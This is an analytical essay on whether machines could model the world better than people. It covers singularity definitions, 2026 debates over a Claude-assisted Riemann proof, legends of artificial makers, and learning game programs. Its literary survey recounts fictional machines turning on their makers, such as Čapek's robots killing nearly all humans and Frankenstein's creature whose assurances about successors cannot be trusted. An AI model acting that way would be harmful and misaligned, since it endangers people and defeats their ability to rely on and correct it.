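# The technological singularity: could machines come to model the world better than people?

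## What the hypothesis says and how it can be tested

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which machine-driven progress becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee. The mathematician John von Neumann applied the word "singularity" to technology in the 1950s, and the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised it in a 1993 essay. For a long time mostly futurists and novelists discussed the idea, but company executives took it up in 2026. Kahn (2026) reported in *Welcome to the singularity* that Elon Musk said in January that the singularity had begun, and that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed in July. In August the founders of the payments company Stripe dated its start to 1 January. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun that year.

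The executives did not all mean the same thing by "singularity", and some may not have meant anything very definite. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, complained in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that, as far as he knew, none of them had defined the term. He tried several definitions himself (growth beyond human control, humans merging with machines, a future nobody can foresee) and found that the world of July 2026 met none of them.

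One version of the hypothesis that is precise enough to test is that a system that improves its own models of the world could come to predict, explain and steer the world better than people can. How plausible this is depends a good deal on what a model is and what "better" means.

### Tide tables and gravitation

A model is a representation of some part of the world that can be used to predict it, explain it or choose actions in it. A model can do one of these well without doing the others well. Models of the tides are an example.

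A harbour office can make a tide table with a gauge and some patience. It records the height of the water at one port for a year or more and then fits the record with a sum of waves:

h(t) = h₀ + A₁cos(ω₁t + φ₁) + A₂cos(ω₂t + φ₂) + …

The frequencies ω come from astronomy (at most ports the largest wave repeats every 12.42 hours). The size A and delay φ of each wave come from the port's tide gauge. The sum of the waves predicts the times of high water years ahead, accurately enough for a captain to navigate by. But a reader can't learn from the sizes and delays why the sea rises at all, and the figures for one port can't be used at another.

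Newton's theory of gravitation explains the tides. The Moon pulls the near side of the Earth harder than the centre, and the centre harder than the far side. If M is the Moon's mass, d its distance, r the Earth's radius and G the gravitational constant, the difference in pull per unit mass between the near side and the centre is about 2GMr/d³. The difference between the centre and the far side is almost the same, so water rises on both sides of the Earth, and most ports have two high tides a day. The formula also covers cases that no gauge has recorded. A Moon at twice the distance would raise tides one eighth as strong. The Sun is 27 million times as massive as the Moon but about 390 times as far away, so its effect should be a little under half the Moon's.

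The formula explains a great deal about tides, but on its own it predicts them badly at any particular harbour. In an idealised ocean covering the whole globe, the Moon would raise a tide of roughly half a metre. In the Bristol Channel the water can rise more than twelve metres, because the coast and the seabed funnel it. The tide table predicts these local tides well, though it explains almost nothing about them.

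Intervention, the use of a model to choose actions, can require more than accurate forecasts. The captain needs only the table, since one ship does not disturb the tide. But if an engineer builds a barrage across the estuary, it will change the flow that the gauge recorded, and the old sizes and delays will no longer hold. The engineer therefore needs a model of causes, in this case gravitation and the movement of water over that seabed. Good forecasts under existing conditions are weak evidence that a system could choose actions well when those actions change the conditions.

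Modelling capacity is how well a person, group or machine can build and improve models, and over how wide a range of subjects. A finished tide table has none, an office that can make a tide table for any port has some, and Newton had a great deal. The singularity hypothesis is about this capacity, so a single model does not establish the hypothesis, however far it outperforms people.

### Three claims under one name

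The oldest claim is that technological change is accelerating, which does not require an intelligent machine. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching a singularity "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Vinge (1993) quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and remarked that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress, not superhuman intellect. Stripe's evidence is relevant to this claim. Kahn reported that incorporations through one of its products had more than doubled and that new sign-ups had risen by half in a year. This may well show that AI tools are helping people start businesses, but not that any machine understands business better than they do.

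Vinge described the singularity as a limit on foresight, a point where "our models must be discarded", and he based his argument on the speed of modelling. Animals adapt to new problems, he wrote, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try everything out in the world itself. Humans can run "what if's" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds, he argued, would differ from humans as radically as humans differ from other animals. He thought this limit already affected his fellow science-fiction writers, who kept meeting "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate carefully. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

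In a 1998 online discussion, the economist Robin Hanson and others pressed Vinge on how opaque the future after the singularity would be. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, reduced his position to two statements: that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity – Clarifying Timing Claims*, was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". The weaker wording is easier to believe but harder to test, since understanding comes in degrees.

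In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to far surpass any person at every intellectual activity would also surpass people at designing machines, and so could design a better machine. The result would be an intelligence explosion, with each generation of machines improving on the last.

Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on the risks of advanced AI, sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools along similar lines. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, pairs them with the futurist Ray Kurzweil (accelerating change), Vinge and Good. The schools are not especially compatible. Yudkowsky described the strong form of accelerating change as the view that change follows smooth curves, which makes the future predictable to that extent. Anyone who accepts this view has a reason to doubt Vinge's claim that the future after the singularity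 is unpredictable.

Vinge's claim and Good's are also independent, although people often treat them as one. Vinge's is about the limits of people's ability to model the world, while Good's is about machines becoming better at it. Even if no machine ever designs a better machine, human foresight could still fail. Vinge listed other routes to superhuman intelligence, including biological improvement of the brain and interfaces that join people closely to computers. If a few thousand people were altered in this way, everyone else might no longer be able to understand or predict events.

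If machines design better machines, generation after generation, and produce forecasts people can use and explanations people can follow, then machine modelling would improve explosively and human foresight would improve with it. But the machines would also act, and people would have to predict those actions too. This is a serious objection to the claim about human foresight, but it depends on a further premise about how far people could anticipate the machines, and Good's argument does not include one. Finney (1998), a participant in the discussion with Vinge, thought people might be able to predict some of the machines' actions, because even if humans were like ants to the new minds, ants successfully predict some of what humans do.

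### What counts as surpassing people

A human baseline is the human performance a machine is compared with: that of one person, an expert, a crowd, or a science with its instruments. Good's baseline was any individual, "however clever". Kurzweil's, in Kahn's summary, was the collective intelligence of humanity, which is much harder to beat. For example, the cleverest oceanographer alive would make a bad tide table without gauges, colleagues or old records, so a machine that made a better one than hers would not necessarily have outperformed oceanography as a whole.

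Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way", as quoted in Outlook India. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney reject the picture behind such definitions. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports their view that there is "no single ladder" that humans and machines are both climbing, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do. They are right that an overall ranking makes little sense while the results are so mixed, but it could make sense one day, because a machine that was ahead in every subject would be ahead overall however the results were combined.

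A machine may also be ahead of people by being faster or different in kind. Vinge called a human-like mind run at very high speed "weak superhumanity", but he doubted that speed was enough, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to one human insight. Finney considered size and detail as well as speed. His example was IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which could examine billions of positions. No human player does anything comparable, but chess is a single game with fixed rules, and searching it deeply falls far short of modelling an economy.

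Finally, the machine may have had help. In 1993 Vinge guessed that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test, and he proposed letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. When such a team wins, it is not obvious how much the machine contributed. It is also unfair to compare a machine that can use a science's accumulated data with a person who has only pencil and paper.

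Because of these ambiguities, the same three questions apply to every case from here on. First, which human baseline was the machine compared with? Second, who or what improved its model? It may have been programmers, a learning procedure they set up, or the machine changing its own methods, and only the last is direct evidence of self-improvement. Third, can people understand the result, and can they use it? People can use a result without understanding it, as the captain does with a tide table.

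Impressions are a poor substitute for such questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom The Week also quoted, compared the singularity to the horizon of a black hole. Someone who falls through is cut off from the rest of the universe forever, yet everything seems the same as before. If that is right, life feeling normal is no evidence against a singularity, and an executive's sense of having entered one is not much evidence for it.

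### Musk's announcement and LeCun's reply

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured where the zeta function equals zero. The locations of these zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each logical step. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the code proves the right statement and that the proof is valid.

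On 22 November Musk replied to a post about the hypothesis, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity", according to the headline of El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). He named no model and gave no evidence, though he had called the proof a feat of superintelligence the day before. Within hours Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence" in a post that NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) printed in full. LeCun wrote that there was still no car that could drive itself in all conditions, a task most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours of practice, and no robot that came close to what an 8-year-old can do untrained.

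The two men were using different baselines. The proof solved a problem that had defeated a whole field for 167 years, but only in one subject. LeCun compared machines with an ordinary teenager in the physical world. If superintelligence means surpassing people in every way, one clear counterexample is enough to show that machines haven't reached it, and LeCun had one. Some of his readers objected that driverless cars already carry paying passengers, and that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. The second objection is a fair point against his figure of 20 hours, but it doesn't show that driverless cars can drive everywhere.

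But LeCun's reply has little bearing on the singularity hypothesis. Good's explosion requires machines that are good at designing machines, and a system might do that without being able to park a car. Musk's evidence has little bearing either, since proving a theorem is a different task from building a better AI. Both men also have money at stake. Musk has invested heavily in AI, and Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) reported that LeCun's new company had raised $1.03 billion to develop systems that learn to predict the consequences of their actions, as an alternative to language models.

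Alpöge describes a collaboration with Claude. According to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov relied on a tool from calculus that fails when the objects are whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced it with a series of transformations, and Claude worked out how many the argument needed. Near the end, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me". This is strong evidence of mathematical ability, but Alpöge describes no step at which Claude improved its own methods.

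Alpöge admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported on 2 December that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard had noted that no human yet fully understood the proof. Mathematicians can use the result without knowing why it is true, much as the captain uses the table. They have better grounds for relying on it, since no barrage can make a valid proof go wrong.

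Of the three claims, this best fits Vinge's, in the modest form he gave it in 1998, where progress is harder to understand than past advances. The difficulty may not last. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reported that by 25 November Alpöge's colleagues, again with Claude's help, had cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, had meanwhile used three AI systems to help write an account of its ideas for human readers. The version dated 22 November ran to 265 pages, and several intermediate results still had no proof that a researcher could easily follow.

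## Legends and satires of artificial makers

People told stories about artificial minds long before anyone could build a calculating machine. In some, a person makes a living or thinking creature. In others, the thing a person makes goes on to produce knowledge, or more things like itself. The singularity hypothesis depends on the second kind of creation. One artificial person, however lifelike, would add a single mind to the billions that already exist, but a device that could make discoveries or build its own successor might change what people know very quickly.

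### Artificial people

The Babylonian Talmud, a collection of rabbinic law and lore from late antiquity, contains a very short story about an artificial man. In Posen Library's translation, *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025), a rabbi named Rava creates a man and sends him to a colleague, Rabbi Zeira. Zeira speaks to the man, gets no answer, concludes that one of his colleagues made him, and orders him back to dust. In the next lines, two other rabbis, Hanina and Oshaya, study a Book of Creation every Sabbath eve and so obtain a calf, which they eat.

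Zeira tests the artificial man by talking to him. Any ordinary person could pass, but the man fails at once. *The Golem in the age of artificial intelligence* (Vudka, 2020) compares this to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation. Zeira's test also tested the maker. Vudka quotes Moshe Idel, a historian of Jewish mysticism, who thought that a rabbi able to make a speaking man would have done something similar to God's creation of Adam. In a later story, the sage Ben Sira and his companions make a man who can speak. They write *emet*, "truth", on his forehead, and he begs them never to repeat the experiment. They erase the first letter, which leaves *met*, "dead", and he turns to ashes.

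A Hebrew work called *Sefer Yetzirah*, the Book of Creation, survives, but scholars are not sure it is the book Hanina and Oshaya studied. In Sefaria's text, God carves, weighs, exchanges and combines the 22 letters of the Hebrew alphabet, and forms every living being with them. The letters sit on a wheel with 231 "gates", which a translator's note explains as the lines joining every possible pair. Each letter can pair with 21 others, so counting each pair once gives 22 × 21 / 2 = 231.

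Longer combinations multiply much faster. Another passage, reproduced on the website of the Walter Benjamin Research Syndicate, treats letters as stones and their arrangements as houses. Two stones build two houses, three build six, and seven build 5,040. In general, n letters have n × (n − 1) × … × 1 arrangements, so all 22 letters, each used once, have more than a billion trillion. Medieval readers took the book as a guide to making a man, but nobody could find the right arrangement by trying them all. In the stories, the rabbi succeeds because he is learned and pious, and the creature contributes nothing.

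The name "golem" came centuries after Rava, and the most famous golem, now associated with the Prague rabbi Judah Loew (died 1609), came later still. According to the National Endowment for the Humanities' *Golem Revival*, Loew, his contemporaries and his disciples never mentioned a golem in their works, and the legend first appeared in the early nineteenth century. Dekel and Gurley's *How the Golem Came to Prague* (2013) also dates its emergence to the first half of that century. At first this golem only fetched water and chopped wood. In 1909 Yudl Rosenberg, a rabbi in Warsaw, published a book of its adventures, which he presented as an eyewitness account by Loew's son-in-law. Leiman's *The Adventure of the Maharal of Prague in London* (2002) identifies the book as a literary hoax.

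The servant that runs out of control appears only in these later versions, so the mathematician Norbert Wiener was using a fairly modern story when he compared learning machines to the Prague golem in *God and Golem, Inc.* None of these golems makes another golem or learns how to make one.

Greek myth treated making people as a craft more than a holy act. Falk (2025), in *'Artificial intelligence' myths have existed for centuries*, cites the historian Adrienne Mayor, who found that ancient artists often showed Prometheus making human beings with ordinary tools in an ordinary workshop. Prometheus also gave people fire, the same fire that the smith-god Hephaestus used to make Pandora, the first woman. Falk concludes that in these myths human beings are themselves a kind of artificial intelligence, with some of their makers' power to create.

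### The head, the wheels and the zairja

Gerbert of Aurillac, a learned astronomer, became Pope Sylvester II in 999. William of Malmesbury, an English historian writing in the 1120s, credited him with a mechanical clock and a water-powered organ at Rheims. William also wrote that Gerbert cast the head of a statue when the planets were about to begin their courses. In his account, the head "spake not unless spoken to", and then truthfully answered yes or no.

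Gerbert asked the head whether he would be pope, and it answered yes. He asked whether he would die before he sang mass at Jerusalem, and it answered no. He did not intend to go to Jerusalem, so he was in no hurry to repent of his pact with the devil. But a church in Rome was also called Jerusalem. On a day when he was due to sing mass there, he fell ill, consulted the head again, and realised that he was dying.

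Falk describes the head as a general-purpose prediction machine, which was natural to imagine building from astronomy, then the most powerful science of prediction. If the story were true, the head would have been a better forecaster than any person. But it gave Gerbert one-word answers without reasons. With an explanation, he would have known which Jerusalem the answer referred to. A captain can use a tide table without understanding how it was calculated because he knows exactly what its entries refer to, but Gerbert lacked that knowledge and would have been better off not asking. The head also learned nothing, since Gerbert fixed its powers when he cast it.

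In an earlier version of the story, which has no device, Gerbert asks a demon the question about his own death. According to a note on a University of Konstanz website, this version comes from Cardinal Beno, who was writing against Pope Gregory VII. Historians connect William's version with the arrival of Arabic science in Europe. Truitt (2012), in *Celestial Divination and Arabic Science in Twelfth-Century England*, takes it as evidence of how far that science had reached England, while Ricklin (2015), in *Der Philosoph als Nekromant*, sees mainly fear of the new learning. William himself remarked that common people like to accuse outstanding scholars of dealing with the devil, though he thought Gerbert's gruesome death counted against him. The story is good evidence of what people thought about astronomers, but it doesn't show that anyone built a talking head.

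Ramon Llull, a philosopher from Majorca who died around 1316, designed a real device with three concentric discs, each marked with the same nine letters. The letters stand for attributes of God and other basic concepts. B, C and D, for example, stand for goodness, greatness and eternity. A user can turn the discs to find all 84 sets of three different letters (9 × 8 × 7 / 6). The user might combine B, C and D to ask whether any goodness is great enough to be eternal.

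Llull's discs ensured that the user missed no combination, but the user still had to answer the questions by applying Llull's definitions and rules of argument. Llull hoped to convert Muslims and Jews by reasoning, so he chose attributes of God that they already accepted. The discs could therefore help show what followed from shared beliefs, but not whether those beliefs were true.

The zairja was a divining chart that the North African historian Ibn Khaldun described in his *Muqaddimah* of 1377. The operator wrote out the letters of a question and added others according to the part of the zodiac that was rising at the time. A long fixed procedure then picked out letters that spelt a reply in rhyming verse. Ibn Khaldun found the technique remarkable, but he denied that it could reveal the future. He thought that the reply fitted the wording of the question, which was no reason to expect it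 to be true.

Ibn Khaldun did not think every surprising answer was a trick. In one of his examples, a buyer takes any number of silver coins, puts three copper coins beside each, and buys one bird with all the copper. The buyer then spends the silver on birds at the same price and always ends up with nine birds. A silver coin is worth 24 coppers, so n silver coins are worth 24n coppers, and a bird costs 3n. The silver therefore buys eight birds, in addition to the one bought with copper. Someone who doesn't notice this relation may think the answer is magic, although it was already contained in the question. Future events are not contained in the question, and Ibn Khaldun held that nobody could infer them without knowing their causes, which rearranging the question's letters does not reveal.

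### Swift's engine

In Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels* (1726), a professor at the Academy of Lagado has built a machine that he promises will let "the most ignorant person" write books on philosophy, politics, mathematics and theology without any study. According to *The Engine*, an encyclopedia entry on the machine, the scholar Anthony Bonner thought Swift was mocking Llull.

The machine is a frame twenty feet square, filled with dice-sized wooden blocks linked by wires. Paper covers every side of each block, and on these papers the professor has written all the words of his language, in all their grammatical forms and in no order. Forty pupils stand round the frame, each holding an iron handle. When they turn the handles, the blocks move and form a new arrangement of words. Thirty-six of the pupils then read along the lines, and wherever they find three or four words that could be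 part of a sentence, they dictate them to the other four pupils. They do this for six hours a day. They have filled several large volumes with broken sentences, which the professor means to piece together into a complete body of the arts and sciences.

The frame only shuffles words, and the pupils select the results for grammar alone. If it turned up "tides rise twice daily" and later "tides rise thrice daily", they would write down both. Since the pupils judge only form, if a share p of the well-formed statements on the frame are true, the same share of the statements in the volumes will be true. The professor wants the public to pay for five hundred such frames, which would give him five hundred times as many statements, both true and false, and no way to tell them apart. A reader who already knew about tides could cross out the false statements about them, but would not need the book.

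The professor also says that he has calculated the proportions of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech in books. The Chip Letter's *The Engine* calls the machine a language model on this basis, disagreeing with Chris Garcia of the Computer History Museum, who thought it was closer to a random-number generator. The Chip Letter has a point, since counting words in books is a way of learning from them, and a frame with the right proportions would produce more usable fragments at each turn. But a true book about tides can have exactly the same proportion of nouns as a false one, so the counts give the professor at best a crude model of writing.

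A test of truth alone would not rescue the professor's project. In mathematics a computer can supply such a test by checking a proof written in Lean. If the blocks carried Lean's symbols and the pupils kept only what Lean accepted, everything in the volumes would be valid, but the volumes would be almost empty. A hundred different symbols can form 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings a thousand symbols long, and hardly any of them prove anything interesting. The professor would need both a test and a way to make promising combinations more often than hopeless ones, as modern programs that generate and test variants do.

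Jacques de Vaucanson built clockwork figures in eighteenth-century France. His mechanical piper had lips, lungs and fingers and blew a real pipe. Falk reports the historian Jessica Riskin's finding that Vaucanson had to make significant discoveries in acoustics before the piper would play in tune. If he was wrong about how breath makes a note, he could hear the mistake. He had no such test for his famous duck, which appeared to eat and digest. Only spectators judged it, and pellets hidden inside the mechanism were enough to satisfy them. Building a machine can therefore lead to knowledge when the machine fails noticeably if its builder is mistaken. The knowledge of acoustics was Vaucanson's, however, since the piper only played as he had built it to.

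### Creatures that multiply

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is mostly about one artificial person, but it includes an argument about reproduction. Victor Frankenstein's creature learns to speak by secretly watching a family, then educates himself from books. Unlike the golem and the head, he improves his own understanding of the world, and nobody set out to teach him. He then demands a mate and promises that they will live far away from people.

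Victor agrees to make a second creature, but tears it to pieces before it is finished. He fears that the pair would have children and that "a race of devils" would spread across the earth. He also realises that the female would be able to think, and might refuse to keep a promise the first creature made before she existed. This is a good reason not to rely on a creature's assurances about its successors. The fear about children is more familiar, and would apply even if they were no cleverer than their parents, as long as there were many of them.

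In 1863, four years after Darwin published his theory of evolution, Samuel Butler applied it to machinery in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, signed Cellarius. Butler traced machines from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, then the largest ship in the world, and was struck by how fast they had advanced compared with animals. He suggested that usefulness to people did for machines what natural selection did for living things. He thought small watches, which had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, might one day drive clocks to extinction. He concluded that we were "ourselves creating our own successors", and that machines would come to treat us roughly as we treat horses and dogs.

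Butler was at least half joking. The machines in his argument get better because people choose and build better ones, so the ability to improve them lies with people. Butler wavered on whether this would change. He wrote that the making of new machines "will remain always in our hands", but a few sentences later that machines might eventually develop reproductive organs of their own. He noted that machines already helped to make machines, though the days of "flirtation, courtship, and matrimony" seemed remote.

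Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise* connects the letter with "The Book of the Machines" in Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). Butler argues better in the novel. Red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, but nobody denies that it reproduces, so machines can count as reproducing even if they need people to do it. This is right about reproduction, but it gives less support to the idea that machines improve themselves, because an engineer decides what the next engine will be like, while a bee only carries pollen.

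Butler ends the letter by demanding "war to the death" against every machine. He adds that if people reply that this is impossible, they have admitted that they are already slaves. But people can depend on something without being enslaved to it, as they do with wheat, which they couldn't give up either.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", has a more plausible account of how the number of artificial beings might grow out of control. Its robots are artificial workers of flesh and blood. *Encounters with Emergent Deities* (Hipple, 2020) quotes a passage in which there are so many robots that people are becoming superfluous. Universities petition for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse and governments want more robots for their armies, so the number keeps growing without any robot planning it. Then the robots revolt and kill everyone except one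 man.

The robots soon find they can't make more robots. A character has burned the only copy of the recipe, and they beg the survivor, a builder, to rediscover it, but he can't. Čapek's robots can defeat humanity but can't design a replacement for themselves, let alone a better one. Machines could evidently become dangerous in this way without an intelligence explosion. The play ends with two robots in love, and the builder sends them off as a new Adam and Eve.

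### The singularity and the apocalypse

Stories like these reached the people who built computers. Vudka recalls that in 1965 Gershom Scholem, the founder of the modern study of Jewish mysticism, proposed naming one of Israel's first computers "Golem Aleph" and hoped at its inauguration that it would not destroy the world. Belief in a singularity may come more from such stories than from evidence.

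Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, has argued that the idea of the singularity has a religious model. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, summarise his "Apocalyptic AI" thesis. It chiefly concerns the roboticist Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, whose popular books, Geraci says, borrow their structure from Jewish and Christian texts such as 4 Ezra and Revelation. In his account, both men divide the world into mind and body, or software and hardware. They are unhappy that minds learn slowly and bodies die, and they expect a glorious new world of machine intelligence, which people will enter by copying their minds into machines. Geraci also finds a parallel to the thousand-year reign of Christ, since they expect technology to create a paradise on Earth before it does away with biological life.

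The resemblance is real, at least for Moravec and Kurzweil, but the origin of an idea does not settle whether it is true. The astronomer Johannes Kepler believed that God had designed the solar system according to geometry. This belief led him to wrongly fit the planets' orbits around a nest of regular solids. It also encouraged the long search that ended with his correct discovery that planets move in ellipses. Because the same belief lay behind both ideas, astronomers had to observe the planets to find out which was right.

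Origins can still matter to how much weight other people's belief deserves. Let H be the claim that a singularity is coming, and E the fact that many people enthusiastically predict one. By Bayes' rule,

odds of H given E = odds of H × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false).

If people long for deliverance from death and would predict a machine paradise whether or not one was coming, their enthusiasm is about equally likely either way and doesn't change the odds of a singularity. Geraci's thesis, if correct, is therefore a reason to ignore the enthusiasm, but not to think the prediction false. The enthusiasm would count against the prediction only if it were more likely when no singularity was coming. The same goes for Falk's suggestion that investors believe in AI because they grew up with the myth of Prometheus.

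Most of Geraci's parallels concern death, the body and the copying of minds, so they matter less to the claim that a machine could come to model the world better than people, which doesn't require anybody to live forever. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer whom Vudka quotes, more directly targets Good's idea, calling the intelligence explosion a "mythic state" that ends with a machine almost like God, "and there's a rapture". The word fits some people's hopes very well, but Good argued from a premise about who would be better at designing machines, and comparing his conclusion to the rapture does not address that premise.

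## Game programs that outplayed their makers

If a machine can do only what its maker puts into it, it is hard to see how it could model anything better than its maker does. Ada Lovelace gave the classic statement of this objection in her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

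In the 1950 paper that introduced the Turing test, Alan Turing wrote that machines often surprised him. He thought people denied that machines could surprise them because they assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. The rules of draughts fit on a page, but nobody who has just read them knows the best opening move. Turing also suggested building a machine that would learn like a child, and he expected its teacher to know little about what was going on inside it.

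A pair of dice can surprise the person who made them, so surprise alone doesn't answer Lovelace's objection. In 1952 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave a better answer in his paper "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?" He thought a machine could, if it had a source of random variation and a way to select the variations that won. The designer would only need to know how to tell a win from a loss, not which moves are good. Natural selection had produced capable animals in much the same way, without anyone who knew how to design them.

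A program with 20 settings that can each be on or off has about a million possible combinations. If each setting helps or hurts regardless of the others, and luck plays no part, the program can find the best combination in 20 comparisons, even though its designer may not have known what it was. If the settings interact, the program may need far more. Ashby's machine selects for winning, which is what its designer wants. The professor at Lagado also had plenty of random variation, but his pupils selected for grammar when he wanted truth.

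### Samuel's draughts program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had a draughts program that learned by 1955, and described it in 1959. As Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, explains, the program usually looked at least three moves ahead, and further if a capture was pending. It scored each position it reached with a formula:

score = piece advantage + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆

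Each x compares the two sides on one feature, such as how freely their pieces can move, and each weight w sets how much that feature counts. The program then worked backwards from these scores, assuming that it would always choose the move with the highest score and its opponent the move with the lowest. This gave the current position a score that took the likely replies into account.

Samuel wanted the program to correct the weights in its scoring formula, but that formula was its only measure of a good position. He got around this by using the look-ahead search. A crude formula's score may not reflect that a piece is in danger, but it will reflect the loss once the search reaches a position where the piece is gone. So the program saved the score that the formula gave a position directly, and at its next turn compared it with the score from looking ahead. Samuel called the difference delta.

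As an example with invented numbers, suppose the pieces are level and the formula has only two other terms, mobility with a weight of 8 and control of the centre with a weight of 2. The program is 2 points ahead on mobility and 3 behind in the centre, so the formula gives 8 × 2 − 2 × 3 = 10. At the next turn the deeper search gives 15, so delta is +5 and the first score was too low. Mobility should probably have more weight because it raised the score, and the centre less because it lowered it.

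Samuel made this change indirectly, using a running average for each term of whether it had pushed the score the same way as delta (+1) or the opposite way (−1). Suppose the averages were 0.4 for mobility and 0.2 for the centre, and each new result counts for one sixteenth. Mobility agreed with delta, so its average becomes 0.4 + (1 − 0.4)/16 ≈ 0.44. The centre disagreed, so its average becomes 0.2 + (−1 − 0.2)/16 = 0.125. Mobility's average was twice the centre's and is now 3.5 times as large. Under Samuel's rule, if one average is between n and n + 1 times another, its weight is 2ⁿ times as large, so mobility's weight goes from four times the centre's to eight times. The largest weight stays at a fixed maximum, here 8, so the centre's falls to 1. The same position now scores 8 × 2 − 1 × 3 = 13, which is closer to the deeper search's 15.

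The program practised by playing both sides, called Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same formula for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over its formula. After three failures, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero, in case Alpha had reached a formula that no small change could improve. It also regularly replaced its least useful term with one from a reserve list. This is quite close to Ashby's recipe, although delta made most of the changes far from random.

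Samuel judged the program's play "extremely poor" in the first seven of 28 test games. Some fairly good amateurs who played it between games 15 and 21 found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end people described it as a better-than-average player. Samuel reported that 8 or 10 hours of play were enough for a program to outplay the person who wrote it. After 28 games, however, Samuel's program still could not win with two kings against one when the lone king sat in a double corner.

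Lovelace could still have pointed to how much Samuel contributed. The program found good weights by itself, but he supplied the 38 terms from which it chose 16, and knew of no satisfactory way for it to invent its own. He also set its goal by fixing the piece-advantage term, which made losing pieces count as bad. With the opposite sign, he noted, the program would only have got better at giving its pieces away. Without the term, it might have settled on something useless, such as counting the squares on the board, which gives a score that always matches the result of a deeper search.

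### A game between creator and creature

In *God and Golem, Inc* (1964), Wiener asked whether even a limited creator can play a significant game with its own creature. The Devil contends with God, who made him, in the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, but this can't be a real contest if God is all-powerful. Wiener offered Samuel's checkers program as an example of a creature that could play such a game with a limited creator. He wrote that it beat Samuel fairly consistently after about a day of learning.

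Wiener accepted that in one sense Samuel had built all of the program's intelligence into it, but argued that Samuel could not have foreseen all its new habits, or he would have beaten it easily. This is a good answer to the claim that a maker must know in advance what a machine will do. It doesn't show that the program learned, since a program with fixed weights could also beat its maker by searching more positions than he can. Better evidence of learning is that Samuel's program played badly at first and much better after a few dozen games on the same computer.

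Samuel was also no expert at draughts, and Wiener says that Samuel could beat the program again with a little more instruction and practice. The program had outplayed one amateur for a while. That refutes the claim that no machine can outplay its maker, but it falls far short of showing that the program understood draughts better than people in general.

Wiener's chess-playing friends expected machines to reach master level within 10 to 25 years, after which people would lose interest in chess. The first prediction was roughly right, but people still play.

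### AlphaZero and MuZero

When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it relied on very fast search and a scoring formula that people had largely written. AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, replaced the formula with a neural network, a large set of numbers adjusted during training. DeepMind gave it the rules of each game but no human games to study, and it reached a superhuman level in chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself.

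The network looks at a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search then explores possible continuations. At each point it follows the move with the largest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average estimate found so far after that move, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of times the search has visited the position, n is the number of times it has tried the move, and c is a constant. The search therefore favours moves that have turned out well, along with moves that the network likes but the search has hardly tried. If the network gave a move a probability of 10% and the search ended up spending 40% of its visits on it, training pushes the network's figure towards 40%. Training also pushes the network's estimate of the winner towards the actual result of the game.

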